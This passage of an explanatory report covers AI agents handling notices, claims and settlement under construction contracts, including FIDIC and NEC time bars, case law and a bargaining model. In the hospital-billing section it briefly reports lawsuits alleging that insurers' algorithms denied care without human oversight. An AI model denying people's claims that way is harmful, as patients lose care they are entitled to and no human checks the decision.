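# AI agents administering a contract for both parties: deadlines, disputes and settlement

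## What does contract administration involve, and which parts can AI agents do?

Contract administration is the work of running a contract after the parties have signed it. It includes issuing instructions, keeping records, sending the formal messages the contract requires, valuing finished work, and working out who pays when events depart from the plan. The rules are most developed in construction, where projects last for years and plans usually change. Outsourcing and long-term supply contracts have similar procedures for requesting changes, giving notice of delays or defects, replying within set periods, and escalating disputes from the managers on each side to an outside expert, an arbitrator or a court.

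Companies have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are language-model systems that read records, make decisions and send messages for a party with little or no human review of each step. The company an agent acts for is its principal. If both principals under a contract use agents, the two agents will handle the same claim, and each will have to settle it, insist on a deadline the other side missed, or escalate. There seems to be no published experiment with agents on both sides of a live notice-and-claims procedure, so the evidence has to come from contract law, bargaining theory and tests of agents on similar tasks.

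### Why a signed contract still needs running

A contract can allocate risks in advance, but only in general terms. For example, it may free the contractor, the party that does the work, from the cost of bad weather. Someone must still show that it rained, that the rain stopped the job, and what the stoppage cost. They must also raise the matter in the way the contract prescribes, usually by sending a notice, which is a formal message that the contract requires and gives legal effect.

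Josh Levy, a former construction lawyer who co-founded the contract-software company Document Crunch, gave the law firm Seyfarth the example of a contractor who pays a lawyer $700 an hour for a clause that shifts the cost of rain to someone else. When it rains, the project manager does not know how to give notice properly, so the contractor may have to bear that cost anyway. Levy sells software meant to prevent this mistake, but lawyers who don't sell such software give the same warning about notices.

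### One late drawing, step by step

On a water-treatment plant project, for example, the employer (the party that orders and pays for the work) delivers a drawing 21 days late. The contractor works out that the delay has cost it £300,000. It has 28 days to give notice of a claim (a demand for money or time under the contract) and can lose the whole sum if the notice is late.

The next steps depend on the form of contract. The 2017 edition of the Red Book, a standard form from the international engineers' federation FIDIC, is a convenient guide because it specifies a number of days for most steps.

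The contractor sends its notice to the Engineer, FIDIC's name for the contract administrator, and must then support the claim with records and figures. The Engineer may inspect the contractor's day-to-day records, ask for copies and order the contractor to keep more, as the law firm Fenwick Elliott explains in *The Role of the Engineer in the FIDIC 2017 Editions*. Inspecting the records does not count as accepting them. For the late drawing, the records would include the message that shows when the drawing arrived, site diaries for the idle days and invoices for hired plant.

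Then the Engineer tries to get the parties to agree. The timetable in *FIDIC 2017 Books*, a commentary by the law firm Howard Kennedy, allows 42 days for this. If they don't agree, the Engineer has another 42 days to decide the claim, which FIDIC calls a determination. A party that disagrees with the determination has 28 days to give notice of dissatisfaction, and 42 days after that to refer the matter to the dispute board, a neutral panel that helps the parties avoid disputes and decides the rest. If the Engineer never answers, the claim counts as rejected and the contractor can take it to the board.

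Those periods add up to at most 154 days, or about five months, before the board starts work. The parties can settle the £300,000 at any point in that time, and Fenwick Elliott describe early resolution, without a board or an arbitrator, as the aim of the whole procedure.

FIDIC distinguishes claims from disputes. CMS, another law firm, notes that the 2017 edition splits the old claims clause into one clause for claims and one for disputes. The late drawing is only a claim while the Engineer is dealing with it. It normally becomes a dispute once the Engineer has finished and one side has objected in time. The board's decision is then provisionally binding, and a party that still objects can go to arbitration. Contracts in Britain more often send disputes to adjudication, in which a neutral person quickly makes a decision that binds unless a court or arbitral tribunal later changes it.

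Besides the deadlines for that one drawing, the same few people have others to track. The Engineer has 21 days to comment on the contractor's first programme and 14 days for each revised one. If an instruction looks to the contractor like a variation, meaning a change to the agreed work with its effect on price and time, the contractor must give notice immediately, before starting the work, and the Engineer has seven days to reply. Howard Kennedy report that Michael Sergeant raised a worry at a 2017 FIDIC users' conference that the contractor would refuse to start without a formal variation, and the employer would not have one issued because it would then have to pay. The drafters seem to have wanted the work to go ahead and the disagreement to be dealt with later as a claim, but the clause does not make this explicit.

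### Who acts for whom

Project and commercial managers act for the contractor. The employer has managers too, but most of what the contractor receives comes from the contract administrator. This is the engineer, architect or project manager who issues instructions and assesses claims under the contract.

The employer appoints and pays the contract administrator, who nevertheless has to be fair to both sides on some matters. Under the 2017 FIDIC form, the Engineer acts for the employer by default but must act "neutrally" when determining a claim, and does not need the employer's consent to do so. Howard Kennedy quote FIDIC's guidance that the Engineer "treats both Parties even-handedly, in a fair minded and unbiased ...". The duty of neutrality does not cover payment certificates, although the Engineer may end up having to determine a disagreement over one. Under the 1999 edition, according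 to Howard Kennedy's *The Employer's Agent*, the Engineer was also essentially the employer's agent but had to make determinations and certify payments fairly. English law requires fairness more generally. Fenwick Elliott cite *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974) for the rule that contract administrators must act in a fair and unbiased manner.

On many projects the administrator's own firm produces the drawings. If a drawing is late, the administrator may be deciding what the employer owes for a delay that began in the administrator's own office.

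Even if both parties use agents, the contract therefore still needs a third participant, the Engineer, and the 2017 form requires a person in that role. The Engineer must be a qualified professional engineer. If the employer appoints a firm, the firm must name a natural person to act for it. The Engineer can delegate many tasks but not determinations. Read literally, these terms do not allow an AI agent to determine the £300,000 claim, though nothing in them obviously stops an agent from preparing the draft that the Engineer signs. It is doubtful that anyone meant these terms to settle what AI agents may do. According to a lawyers' article in AWCI Construction Dimensions (2026), most construction contracts assume human decision makers, and existing forms do not specifically address AI.

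### Three degrees of delegation

A company can give an AI system a few contract administration tasks or many, and which tasks it delegates matters more than whether the vendor calls the product an agent.

At the lowest degree of delegation, software only drafts. It reads the drawing log, detects that the drawing came 21 days late, finds the notice clause and writes the notice. The contractor's commercial manager reads the notice and decides whether to send it.

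A company goes further when it lets the agent send messages within limits. The agent then has a mandate, meaning the instructions, limits and approval rules set by its principal. The contractor's mandate might let its agent give notice of any late drawing without a manager's approval, while a manager still controls the sum claimed. The other party's agent might acknowledge the notice and ask for records.

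The most that can be delegated to the agents is the decisions themselves. The contractor's agent chooses whether to claim the £300,000 and what smaller sum to accept. The employer's agent chooses whether to pay, reject the claim or make an offer.

The boundaries between these tasks are blurry. A manager who approves forty drafts in a morning has in effect delegated sending them. Drafting also involves legal judgement, even when it looks clerical. For example, the 28-day period might run from the date a drawing was due or from the date it arrived. If the drawing arrives three weeks late, the contractor has one week left on the first reading and four on the second. Any deadline that software displays therefore depends on which reading it uses.

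### What was in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the available products draft documents. Document Crunch is probably the best established. More than 500 general contractors and construction managers had used it on over 10,000 projects by April 2026, when the technology company Trimble agreed to buy it, according to ENR's *Trimble Acquires Document Crunch, Plans to Integrate Agentic AI Contract Review*. AEC Magazine's *Trimble to acquire construction AI risk management specialist* reports that it helps produce delay notifications, among other documents. The project count covers every use of the software, so it doesn't show how many notices the software drafted.

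The product that best fits the late drawing comes from Cyberate, an Australian vendor. In *Capture commercial change before the evidence disappears*, Cyberate claims that its agent spots possible claims in instructions, logs and programme changes, tracks the notice deadlines, collects the evidence and drafts the claim. The agent sends ambiguous clauses to a person. Cyberate says that the agent submits nothing and that people decide the commercial position and negotiate. Vendors divide the administrator's work between AI and people in much the same way. In *The future of construction administration*, which the American Institute of Architects published with the software company Part3 and without endorsing it, AI compares documents and drafts preliminary replies, while the architect decides and signs.

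Procore, a large seller of construction-management software, is gradually moving from agents that draft documents towards agents that send them. In May 2026 it announced agents that start work on their own, for instance when a change order arrives, and can update records and generate documents. A human must approve any action before it becomes final. The newly built-in version was then in private beta, but by July Procore had 20 agents on general sale, according to CIMdata's *Procore Introduces Digital Coworker Packages, Expands AI Agent Library, and Previews Skills* (2026). One of them reviews changes, drawings and project records for cost exposure and schedule risk, which gives a contractor much of what it needs to estimate the cost of a late drawing. Procore also reports that one customer, the builder Haskell, cut its reviews of contractors' technical submissions from seven days to ten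 minutes. This result comes from the vendor's own announcement and concerns technical review, not claims.

Evidence of agents that send or approve without a person is thinner, and nearly all of it comes from people who sell software. In *How AI Agents are Transforming Construction*, an article on Procore's website, Tell, Siegel and colleagues write that agents can give initial approval to subcontractors' payment applications "within set delegated authorities". In Construction Links Network's *Using AI Agents to Close Process Gaps in Construction* (2025), the software company CMiC made a similar claim about approving standard requests. Construction Executive's *The Use of AI in Construction Contracts* makes the strongest claim about notices, saying that AI can "draft and deploy" the ones a contract requires, but does not report a project where this happened.

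For agents that decide whether to claim, reject or settle under a construction contract, not even a vendor's claim has turned up.

Surveys also suggest that many construction firms are trying AI but few have handed much work over to it. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026), written for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, analysed 1,883 responses from construction in the first quarter of 2026. Early pilots were the most common stage, at 39%. Another 19% reported regular use in specific processes, up from 12% a year before, and about 4% reported widespread or full use. Construction Dive reported that in the institution's 2025 survey, 45% had no AI and 34% were running pilots. These figures cover AI of every kind, so the share of firms using an agent for any part of a claim must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

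Contract managers in other industries use AI more often, for modest tasks. Icertis, which sells contract-management software, reports that 47% of more than 500 practitioners in a 2026 survey said they used AI tools daily, but only one in four reached them through their contract-management software. WorldCC's *AI in contracting 2026* (2026), the report on that survey, says practitioners mostly use AI to summarise contracts and extract data from them.

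The word "agentic" is a poor guide to what a product does. Samsami (2026), in *From Chatbots to Coordinated Agents*, complains that vendors apply it to rule-based automation, to a single call to a language model and to systems that plan for themselves. Samsami also tested a search tool with 24 questions about an invented bridge specification, parts of which later addenda had changed. When the tool had indexed only the original documents, it answered none of the questions about changed parts correctly. With the addenda in the index, it answered half of them correctly. When Samsami made it favour the newest text, it answered all of them correctly, but its score on a set of distractor questions fell from 87.5% to 62.5%. With so few questions, the percentages are rough. But construction contracts are often amended many times, and an agent that reads the standard notice clause instead of the amended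 one will get the notice period for a claim wrong.

### Agents on both sides after signature

No documented case has turned up of AI agents handling notices and claims for both parties to a construction contract. Samsami describes a hypothetical exchange in which a subcontractor's agent and a general contractor's agent message each other about availability. In June 2026 two companies announced that a pair of incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and executed a contract written as both legal prose and code, as reported in Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*. The announcement does not indicate that the agents handled a notice or a contested claim. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bargained for both sides over real goods, but their work ended with the sale.

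The closest existing example is American hospital billing. Hospitals claim payment for treatment, insurers accept or refuse, and both now use AI to do it. "The bots battling the bots is a real thing," the head of one insurer said in Becker's Payer Issues' *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* reports that 44% of large health insurers surveyed in 2024 said they used AI to adjudicate claims. Roy and S K reported in April 2026 that the hospital chain HCA expected AI projects to save it about $400 million that year. Its finance chief had described the company's AI tools as a response to growing denials and underpayment by insurers. Insurers, in turn, say that hospitals' use of AI raises costs. A Blue Cross Blue Shield study put the extra cost of hospitals' AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025, as Emerson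 (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*.

Each of those dollar figures comes from a party to the dispute. How much the algorithms decide is also contested. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana over claims that algorithms denied care without human oversight, according to Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025). Much of this AI may be ordinary prediction software rather than language-model agents. Hospital bills are also numerous, mostly small and coded to a common scheme, whereas the contractor at the water-treatment plant has a single £300,000 claim that depends on how one late drawing affected the work on site.

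## What happens when a party misses a deadline?

If the contractor at the water-treatment plant gives notice of its £300,000 claim on day 35 instead of within the 28 days, it may get nothing, however good the claim is. Many construction contracts contain a time bar, a term under which a party loses a right if it does not give notice by a deadline. Missing other deadlines can harm the employer, who may have to pay whatever the contractor asked for if nobody replies in time.

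### Deadlines for making a claim

Clause 20.1 of FIDIC's 1999 Red Book gave the contractor 28 days to give notice of a claim, counted from when it knew, or should have known, of the event. A contractor that missed the deadline got no extra time or money. The employer only had to give notice of its own claims "as soon as practicable", with no fixed number of days, and the form did not specify what the employer lost by being late. Many practitioners thought this unbalanced, according to Young's *Changes to the Claims provisions in the 2017 FIDIC Red Book*.

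Clause 20.2.1 of the 2017 edition sets the same 28-day limit for both parties for giving notice of a claim. HKA's *The enhanced claims provisions of the 2017 FIDIC contracts* warns that this might be "a real shock" for employers. The full claim is due by a second deadline, at 84 days. If the claiming party has not stated the contractual or other legal basis of its claim by then, its original notice lapses.

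Under the 2017 edition, a contractor that gives notice late can sometimes still pursue its claim. If it gives notice on day 35, the Engineer has 14 days to reply that the notice was late, with reasons. If the Engineer doesn't do so, the notice counts as valid, although the employer can still object and have the Engineer consider the objection along with the claim. If the Engineer does object in time, the contractor can argue that its lateness was justified. The Engineer may then consider whether accepting the late notice would harm the employer and whether the employer already knew of the event, which it could hardly deny if it had delivered its own drawing three weeks late. But Young thinks contractors may find it difficult to justify a late notice, and advises them not to rely on being able to.

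Under clause 61.3 of NEC4, a family of standard contracts common in Britain, the contractor has eight weeks to notify a compensation event, which is NEC's term for an event that entitles the contractor to more money or time. A contractor who misses the deadline loses that entitlement unless an exception applies. CECA's *Lack of response, time-bars and deemed acceptances in NEC contracts* (2025), a briefing for civil engineering contractors, lists the exceptions as events that arise from the Project Manager (NEC's contract administrator) giving an instruction or notification, issuing a certificate or changing an earlier decision. An instruction to change the work, probably the most common compensation event, is therefore exempt, but about two thirds of the listed compensation events are not. The period is seven weeks in the NEC subcontract and four in the short contract.

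Under NEC4, the time bar would probably apply to the late drawing, because the client (NEC's name for the employer) failed to provide something by the date on the agreed programme. If the drawing also changed the work, that change would come from an instruction and so be exempt. The contractor could then lose its claim for the three idle weeks but keep its claim for the extra work.

It can also be hard to tell when the eight weeks begin. The contractor has to notify an event that it believes to be a compensation event, but the time bar runs from when it became aware that the event had happened. NEC's *The mismatch between ‘belief’ and ‘awareness’ in clause 61.3* describes a contractor that finds an unexpected white substance in the ground. Laboratory tests may take more than eight weeks to show that it is asbestos, and by then the contractor may have lost its claim. The article suggests that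 a contractor still unsure near the end of the period should notify anyway. It also reports that companies frequently shorten the eight weeks to four or less.

### When the other side doesn't answer

Missing a deadline under NEC4 can also hurt the client. Several of the deadlines work by deemed acceptance, which means that silence after the deadline counts as agreement. Suppose the contractor quotes £300,000 for the late drawing and the Project Manager does not reply within two weeks. The contractor may then send a reminder. If the Project Manager does not reply within another two weeks, the quotation counts as accepted, including the extra time. The client then owes £300,000, even if a proper assessment would have come to half that.

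CECA lists similar rules for other steps:

| What the Project Manager fails to deal with | Time to respond | Further time after a reminder | Effect of continued silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programme sent for acceptance | 2 weeks | 1 week | The programme counts as accepted |
| The contractor's notice of a compensation event | 1 week | 2 weeks | The event counts as a compensation event |
| The contractor's quotation | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | The price and the extra time count as accepted |
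| The Project Manager's own assessment, promised instead of accepting the quotation | As long as the contractor had to quote | 2 weeks | The contractor's quotation counts as accepted after all |

In the short contract, an unanswered quotation becomes binding without a reminder. Silence on most other matters does not count as acceptance. If the Project Manager does not respond to a design, for example, the contractor has to wait for an answer and can claim for the delay. Under FIDIC's 2017 form, the Engineer's silence on a claim counts as a rejection. An agent that works under both forms therefore has to interpret silence according to the form that applies.

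According to CECA, many of the cloud systems that companies use to run NEC contracts don't record deemed acceptances automatically. Someone with special access has to correct the entry by hand, which is often slow. An agent that relied on such a system could keep negotiating a quotation that its principal already had to pay.

### The argument over time bars

The main argument for time bars is that early notice lets people deal with a problem while they still can. *Conditions precedent and time bars, getting around them* (Jackson and Fong, 2024) quotes an English judge's remark in *Multiplex v Honeywell* (2007) that such terms "serve a valuable purpose". The parties can investigate matters while they are still current, and the employer may be able to withdraw an instruction once it sees the cost. An employer that hears about the late drawing in the first week can check whether the crew is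 really idle, press the designer to finish, and set money aside. A year later the crew has gone, and the employer may have spent its budget on something else.

The argument against time bars is that the contractor's loss may be unrelated to the harm caused by its late notice. A contractor that gives notice one day late loses the same £300,000 as one that gives it a year late, even if the late notice cost the employer nothing. The contractor also loses its extension of time, so it may have to pay the employer damages for finishing three weeks late, even though the employer's own drawing caused the delay. BCLP's *Time bars under FIDIC 2017* (2019) calls this a "manifest absurdity". In *Gaymark*, an Australian court avoided this result by applying the prevention principle, under which a party cannot benefit from a failure that it caused. English courts have generally enforced well-drafted time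 bars anyway.

BCLP also doubt that time bars help much with project management. Employers also get warnings from monthly progress reports and revised programmes, yet FIDIC attaches no time bar to them. Contractors that follow the notice rules are accused of being "overly contractual". BCLP suggest treating a late notice as an ordinary breach of contract, so that the other party could claim only for harm it could prove.

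Clause 20.1 of the 1999 form already has a rule like this for lesser failures. If the contractor gives notice in time but breaks some other requirement, its award is reduced only as far as the failure prevented or prejudiced proper investigation of the claim. Coulson (2026) quotes the rule in *Uniform Building Contractors Ltd v The Water and Sewerage Authority*, a judgment on a pipeline dispute. If the rule also covered late notices, it would reduce the £300,000 by whatever the employer could have saved or checked with an earlier warning. The parties could then argue about the size of that reduction, whereas a time bar usually depends on only two dates. Still, the reasons for time bars justify requiring early notice much better than they justify taking away a late contractor's whole claim.

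### *Uniform Building Contractors v WASA*

Sir Peter Coulson gave that judgment in January 2026 for the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Trinidad and Tobago. It is the clearest recent example of a senior court applying FIDIC's time bar, and it overturned a decision that had put fairness first.

In 2007 Uniform Building Contractors agreed to design and lay 28 kilometres of water pipe for the Water and Sewerage Authority (WASA). The contract used FIDIC's 1999 Yellow Book, the design-and-build form, with fixed prices totalling about TT$28.6 million. The contractor later claimed extra payment for laying pipe in the road instead of the verge, removing unsuitable soil, bringing in other material to fill the trenches, and working at night. WASA ended the contract in 2009, and the contractor sued in 2013.

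The contractor's best witness was the Engineer, Barry Paul, who said he had regarded the four items as variations. Hardly any documents from the time showed how the work had come about. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but in 2023 Trinidad and Tobago's Court of Appeal awarded the contractor TT$13.9 million, which 39 Essex Chambers' *Privy Council reaffirms contractual orthodoxy on variations, engineer authority and conditions precedent* (2026) puts at about US$2 million. The court reasoned that the parties had run the contract with "some flexibility in its actual day to day operation". Neither had insisted on written notices or the time limits, and Paul had agreed that payment would follow later. In its view, Paul had waived the 28 days, and it would be unfair to return to the strict wording later.

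The Privy Council reversed the award. Its first reason was that the contractor had agreed to design and build the pipeline for a fixed price, which covered the four items. That was enough to defeat the claim, so the Privy Council did not need its further conclusions about the time bar. But it set them out at length, and other courts and arbitrators are likely to take them seriously.

Coulson called the contractor's failure to claim under clause 20.1 "fatal". The contractor had known about all four items by the end of 2007 at the latest, so its 28-day time limit had run out well before WASA ended the contract. The Court of Appeal had thought that clause 20.1 stopped applying on termination, but termination only affects the future and cannot revive a claim that is already lost. If the Engineer had failed to deal with the variations properly, the contractor could have used clause 20.1 to force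 a decision.

Paul also could not have waived the clause, because Clause 3.1 bars the Engineer from changing the contract or releasing either side from its obligations. An Engineer who told the contractor not to bother with notices would be doing that. Coulson thought the limit made commercial sense because it protected WASA's managers, who were far from the site, from concessions that might grow out of friendly cooperation between the Engineer and the contractor's staff.

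Only someone with authority from WASA could have given up WASA's rights. The closest evidence was that Paul sent monthly reports to WASA's project director, but nobody put the reports before the court. The contractor also first raised waiver on appeal. If an employer's AI agent tells a contractor not to worry about a deadline, a court would likewise have to ask whether the agent had authority to waive it.

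### Ways round a missed deadline

Contractors sometimes get round a time bar. BCLP report that employers rarely rely on the bar alone in a formal dispute, because tribunals often look for ways to allow a good claim.

The usual argument is waiver, which means giving up a contractual right by words or conduct. Contractors often add estoppel, a rule that can stop a party from going back on a position the other has relied on. Jackson and Fong describe *City Inn v Shepherd* (2010), in which a Scottish court accepted waiver. Nobody had mentioned the time bar during the contract, not even the architect at a meeting where the contractor's claim for more time came up. The Privy Council accepted a similar argument in *Gordon Winter* (2025), where both parties had agreed not to follow the FIDIC procedure.

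*City Inn* would be hard to repeat under a FIDIC contract after the WASA decision, because its outcome depended largely on the architect's silence and a FIDIC Engineer has no power to waive. Coulson also applied a strict test from *Rock Advertising*, a 2018 decision of the UK Supreme Court. The party relying on estoppel must show words or conduct that clearly amounted to dropping the requirement, and something more than an informal promise. In a dispute with Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), the IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) used estoppel to try to overcome its failure to send a report within five working days. The law firm King & Spalding says courts rarely accept such arguments about construction contracts.

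A contractor may also argue that another document served as notice. In *ISG v FK* (2024), a roofing subcontractor, FK, had to give written notice of a delay within 14 days, with details of its likely effects. FK sent ISG, the main contractor, 106 early warnings in about seven months, and later claimed 183 extra days. An adjudicator decided that the clause was a time bar and that FK had complied with it. ISG asked a court to rule that the early warnings were not valid notices and that ISG had not waived the clause. The court refused to decide either point without a full hearing of the facts, though it thought FK had a real prospect of success on waiver. The case is therefore weak authority for treating early warnings as notices.

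A dispute over a hospital building in Kent raised the same problem in 2026. The contractor said that the client, an NHS trust, had supplied permanent mains water almost four months late. The trust replied that the contractor had never notified a compensation event. An adjudicator found no time bar, but the court refused to enforce the decision because the adjudicator had decided the main issue on a basis that neither party had argued. According to BCLP's *NEC, adjudication and natural justice* (2026), the judge did not examine the time bar in detail.

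This argument is harder to make under newer forms. BCLP explain that under FIDIC's 1999 form, a contractor could often use progress reports and minutes of meetings to prove that the employer knew. Under the 2017 form, nothing in a progress report counts as a notice. Wooldridge-Irving's *Understanding the purposes of notifications in NEC4 contracts* explains that NEC4 requires the contractor to send each notification separately from other messages so that nobody overlooks it. An agent that mentions the late drawing only in a weekly summary may therefore not have given notice, even if the summary contains everything the employer needs to know.

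A party that misses the deadline can also argue that the clause is not a time bar. In English law this depends on whether notice is a condition precedent, meaning a step the party must take before a right arises. Under the older test in Fenwick Elliott's *Sub-Clause 20.1*, the clause must state the exact time for notice and make plain that a party that misses it loses its rights. Coulson, citing the Court of Appeal's 2025 decision in the dispute between DBS and TCS, said more broadly that courts commonly find a condition precedent where a contract requires one step before a right arises, and that they usually look for wording that links the two, in the form "if X, then Y". Clause 20.1 has that wording. In the Singapore case *Vim Engineering*, the clause required written instructions for variations but did not say that the contractor would otherwise lose its payment, and the court did not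 treat it as a bar.

Jackson and Fong report that courts have treated ordinary phrases in British JCT building contracts, such as "provided always" and "subject to", as creating conditions precedent, even though the clauses set no fixed number of days. An agent that looks only for a number of days followed by a penalty would miss these conditions.

Even when a time bar is clear, the parties can disagree about when the period starts. In *Obrascon v Gibraltar* (2014), the judge treated clause 20.1 as a condition precedent but said that courts should read it "reasonably broadly" because it can defeat otherwise good claims. NEC's article on clause 61.3 suggests that contractors quote the case.

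In civil-law countries, contractors can argue that an employer acts in bad faith when it relies on a technicality to avoid a debt. Romanian law, for example, allows a more flexible reading of clause 20.1 on this ground than English law does. But BCLP point out that a duty of good faith does not rewrite a contract's express terms, and that the result of a clause both parties freely agreed is not obviously unjust. They see a more promising argument in laws that forbid parties to shorten the period for bringing a claim. That argument is also uncertain, because a time bar may prevent the right from arising in the first place rather than cut short an existing one.

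### Payment notices and "smash and grab"

In Britain, employers also face a strict deadline each time a contractor asks for payment. The *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996* requires the employer to pay the "notified sum" by the final date for payment. This sum is normally the amount the employer considers due, as stated in its payment notice. If the employer sends no valid payment notice, the contractor's figure can become the notified sum. The employer then has one more chance to reduce it, by sending a pay-less notice that gives a lower figure and explains how the employer calculated it. In NEC4 contracts covered by the Act, this notice must arrive at least seven days before the final date for payment.

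An employer that misses the deadlines for both notices has to pay the contractor's figure, even if it is too high. People in the industry call an adjudication to collect that figure a "smash and grab". Fenwick Elliott's *Smash and Grab (AKA Payment Notice Dispute) Adjudications* reports that one English judge said the phrase was "best avoided" because it is pejorative. Fenwick Elliott take a similar view, that these contractors are simply enforcing their right to be paid on time.

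In January 2023 a drywall subcontractor, Gypcraft, applied to Vision Construct for payment of £342,385.52. Vision replied that it owed £125,437.77 and paid that, but its notice was five days late, according to DAC Beachcroft. Vision never sent a pay-less notice. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Construct.law* (2026) records that Gypcraft waited until October 2024 to claim the remaining £216,947.75 in an adjudication. It won the whole sum, plus about £26,000 in interest. A court rejected Vision's arguments about the payment terms in October 2025. *TCC Rejects Technical Arguments on Late Payment Notices* (Couldrey and Bayliss, 2026) concludes that courts will have little patience with excessively technical arguments for not paying.

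Courts can be more forgiving about the content of notices. In a dispute worth over £5.6 million between Laing O'Rourke and Shepperton Studios, an adjudicator had found both of the employer's notices invalid. In March 2026 the court held that a defective payment notice does not automatically invalidate an otherwise valid pay-less notice, as Foot Anstey's *When one notice fails* explains.

An employer that loses a smash and grab adjudication can start a second one over the true value of the work, but it must pay the notified sum first, under a 2018 Court of Appeal ruling described in BCLP's *S&T v Grove [2018]* (2019). An employer that misses a payment notice therefore usually loses money only temporarily, whereas a time bar can permanently end the contractor's right. The employer's loss becomes permanent if the contractor goes bankrupt before repaying the money.

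Smash and grab adjudications, in which one party exploits the other's missed notice, are common. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024), a report from King's College London, found that ten bodies that appoint adjudicators received 2,264 referrals between May 2023 and April 2024, the most on record. In the report's survey of practitioners, 63% of the 163 who answered the question named smash and grab among the most common kinds of claim, and no other kind passed 38%. A foreword to the report misstates this as 63% of all claims. The survey doesn't give a reliable share of cases, because respondents could choose several kinds and many came through Nazzini and Godhe's professional networks. It also doesn't measure how many late notices the other side let pass, because those never reached an adjudicator.

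Bringing such a claim is fairly quick and cheap. Nearly half of the respondents said adjudications typically took 29 to 42 days, and the median answer for the adjudicator's total fees was £12,001 to £14,000. The parties also have to pay their own advisers. The most common claims were worth between £125,001 and £500,000, a range that includes Gypcraft's.

Half the respondents blamed disputes on inadequate contract administration, and 42% on a lack of competence among the people involved. Better software could help with both, but some missed notices may be deliberate. The chair of the Adjudication Society, which worked with King's College on the study, wrote that it was unclear whether people didn't know the procedures or had delayed notices for commercial reasons. A claims consultant from Northern Ireland told Nazzini and Godhe that subcontractors and suppliers hold back notices because they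 fear "damaging relationships and losing work".

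## When does it pay to settle, and when to enforce a missed deadline?

Subcontractors who hold back notices for fear of losing work give up money now to protect income later. An employer whose contractor has missed a deadline faces a similar choice between refusing the claim and paying something to keep the contractor's goodwill. The example below uses the £300,000 claim for the late drawing, but the odds, legal costs and monthly values are only illustrative.

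### The settlement range

Suppose the contractor gave notice in time, and both parties think it has a 60% chance of winning the full £300,000 and will otherwise get nothing. Each would spend £40,000 on the dispute and could not recover that from the other. On average, the contractor would win £180,000 and have £140,000 left after its costs, so it should accept any offer above £140,000. The employer would lose £180,000 on average and spend £40,000, so it should pay any sum below £220,000. The settlement range is therefore £140,000 to £220,000, within which both parties would do better on average by settling than by disputing the claim.

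The range is £80,000 wide because the contractor and employer would together spend that much on the dispute. A stronger or weaker claim moves the range up or down, but disagreement about the odds can eliminate it. If the contractor puts its chance of winning at 80% and the employer puts it at 40%, the contractor will accept no less than £200,000 and the employer will pay no more than £160,000. With these costs, the range disappears once the contractor's estimate exceeds the employer's by about 27 percentage points. Agents that read the same site diaries and reach similar estimates ought to be able to settle, but agents that each believe their own principal's account may not.

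The parties still have to pick a sum within the range, and the midpoint, £180,000, is a reasonable guess. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early model, negotiate the price of an item without knowing each other's limits. Their prices differed from the midpoint by an average of 8.7% of the range, which would be about £7,000 here.

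### A late notice

If the notice arrives on day 35 instead, the contractor can still argue waiver, or that an earlier letter served as notice, but its chance of winning drops to perhaps 10%. Fighting would bring in £30,000 on average and cost £40,000, so the contractor would lose £10,000 on average and should give up if the employer refuses to pay. Enforcing the deadline therefore saves the employer about £180,000, the midpoint it would otherwise have paid.

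Avoiding a fight would still be worth up to £70,000 to the employer, but it has no need to pay if it is confident that the contractor won't start one. The contractor's threat to fight becomes credible again if its chance of winning rises above about 13%, or if the cost of fighting falls below £30,000, which could happen if agents make claims cheap to prepare. The employer is only using a right that the contract gave it, though the contractor may see the refusal as hold-up, which means using the other party's sunk costs to force a worse price on it.

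### The months still to come

This calculation leaves out the rest of the project. A cooperative contractor might start changed work before the paperwork is complete, warn of problems early and let the employer's own late notices pass. Suppose that this cooperation is worth v a month to the employer, and that each month it has a probability d of continuing for another month. If enforcing the deadline ends the cooperation for good, the employer loses v next month with probability d, v the month after with probability d², and so on. The total expected loss is

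vd / (1 − d).

With v = £15,000 and d = 0.95, the loss is £285,000, more than the £180,000 that enforcing saves, so the employer should settle. With d = 0.90, the loss is only £135,000, so the employer should enforce. The loss equals the saving at about d = 0.923.

Few managers could say whether d is 0.90 or 0.95 on their project. But d / (1 − d) is the number of further months of cooperation the employer can expect. That is nine months if d is 0.90, 19 if it is 0.95, and 12 at the switch between enforcing and settling. So the employer can divide the £180,000 by £15,000 and ask whether it expects more than 12 further months of cooperation.

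The formula assumes that the contractor withdraws all cooperation permanently. If the contractor withdraws it for only three months, the employer loses at most £45,000, and enforcing looks much better.

The comparison also assumes that the employer must pay either £180,000 or nothing, which is probably the worse assumption. At d = 0.90 the employer would not pay £180,000 to keep the contractor's cooperation, but it would gain by paying anything under £135,000. The contractor's legal claim is now almost worthless. If the contractor would accept £90,000 and stay cooperative, both parties would do better than under enforcement. The employer would be using the time bar to get a discount. An agent that can only classify a claim as valid or barred will not find that settlement.

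An employer has less reason to overlook a missed deadline as a project nears its end, because there is less cooperation left to lose. With 24 months to go, enforcing costs the employer £360,000 in lost cooperation. With six months to go it costs £90,000, and in the last month almost nothing. An employer that accepted a late notice in the first year may therefore enforce the deadline against an identical one in the third, even if its attitude to the contractor has not changed.

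Game theorists extend this with an argument called backward induction. In the last month, neither party has a reason to hold back. Both can foresee this, so they gain nothing by holding back the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. People don't follow the argument that far. They also have reasons to behave well that outlast the contract, such as winning the next one and keeping their reputation with other clients.

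### Language models as the end approaches

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they expect an interaction to end, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Repeating the game gives each player a reason to cooperate, because the other can retaliate later.

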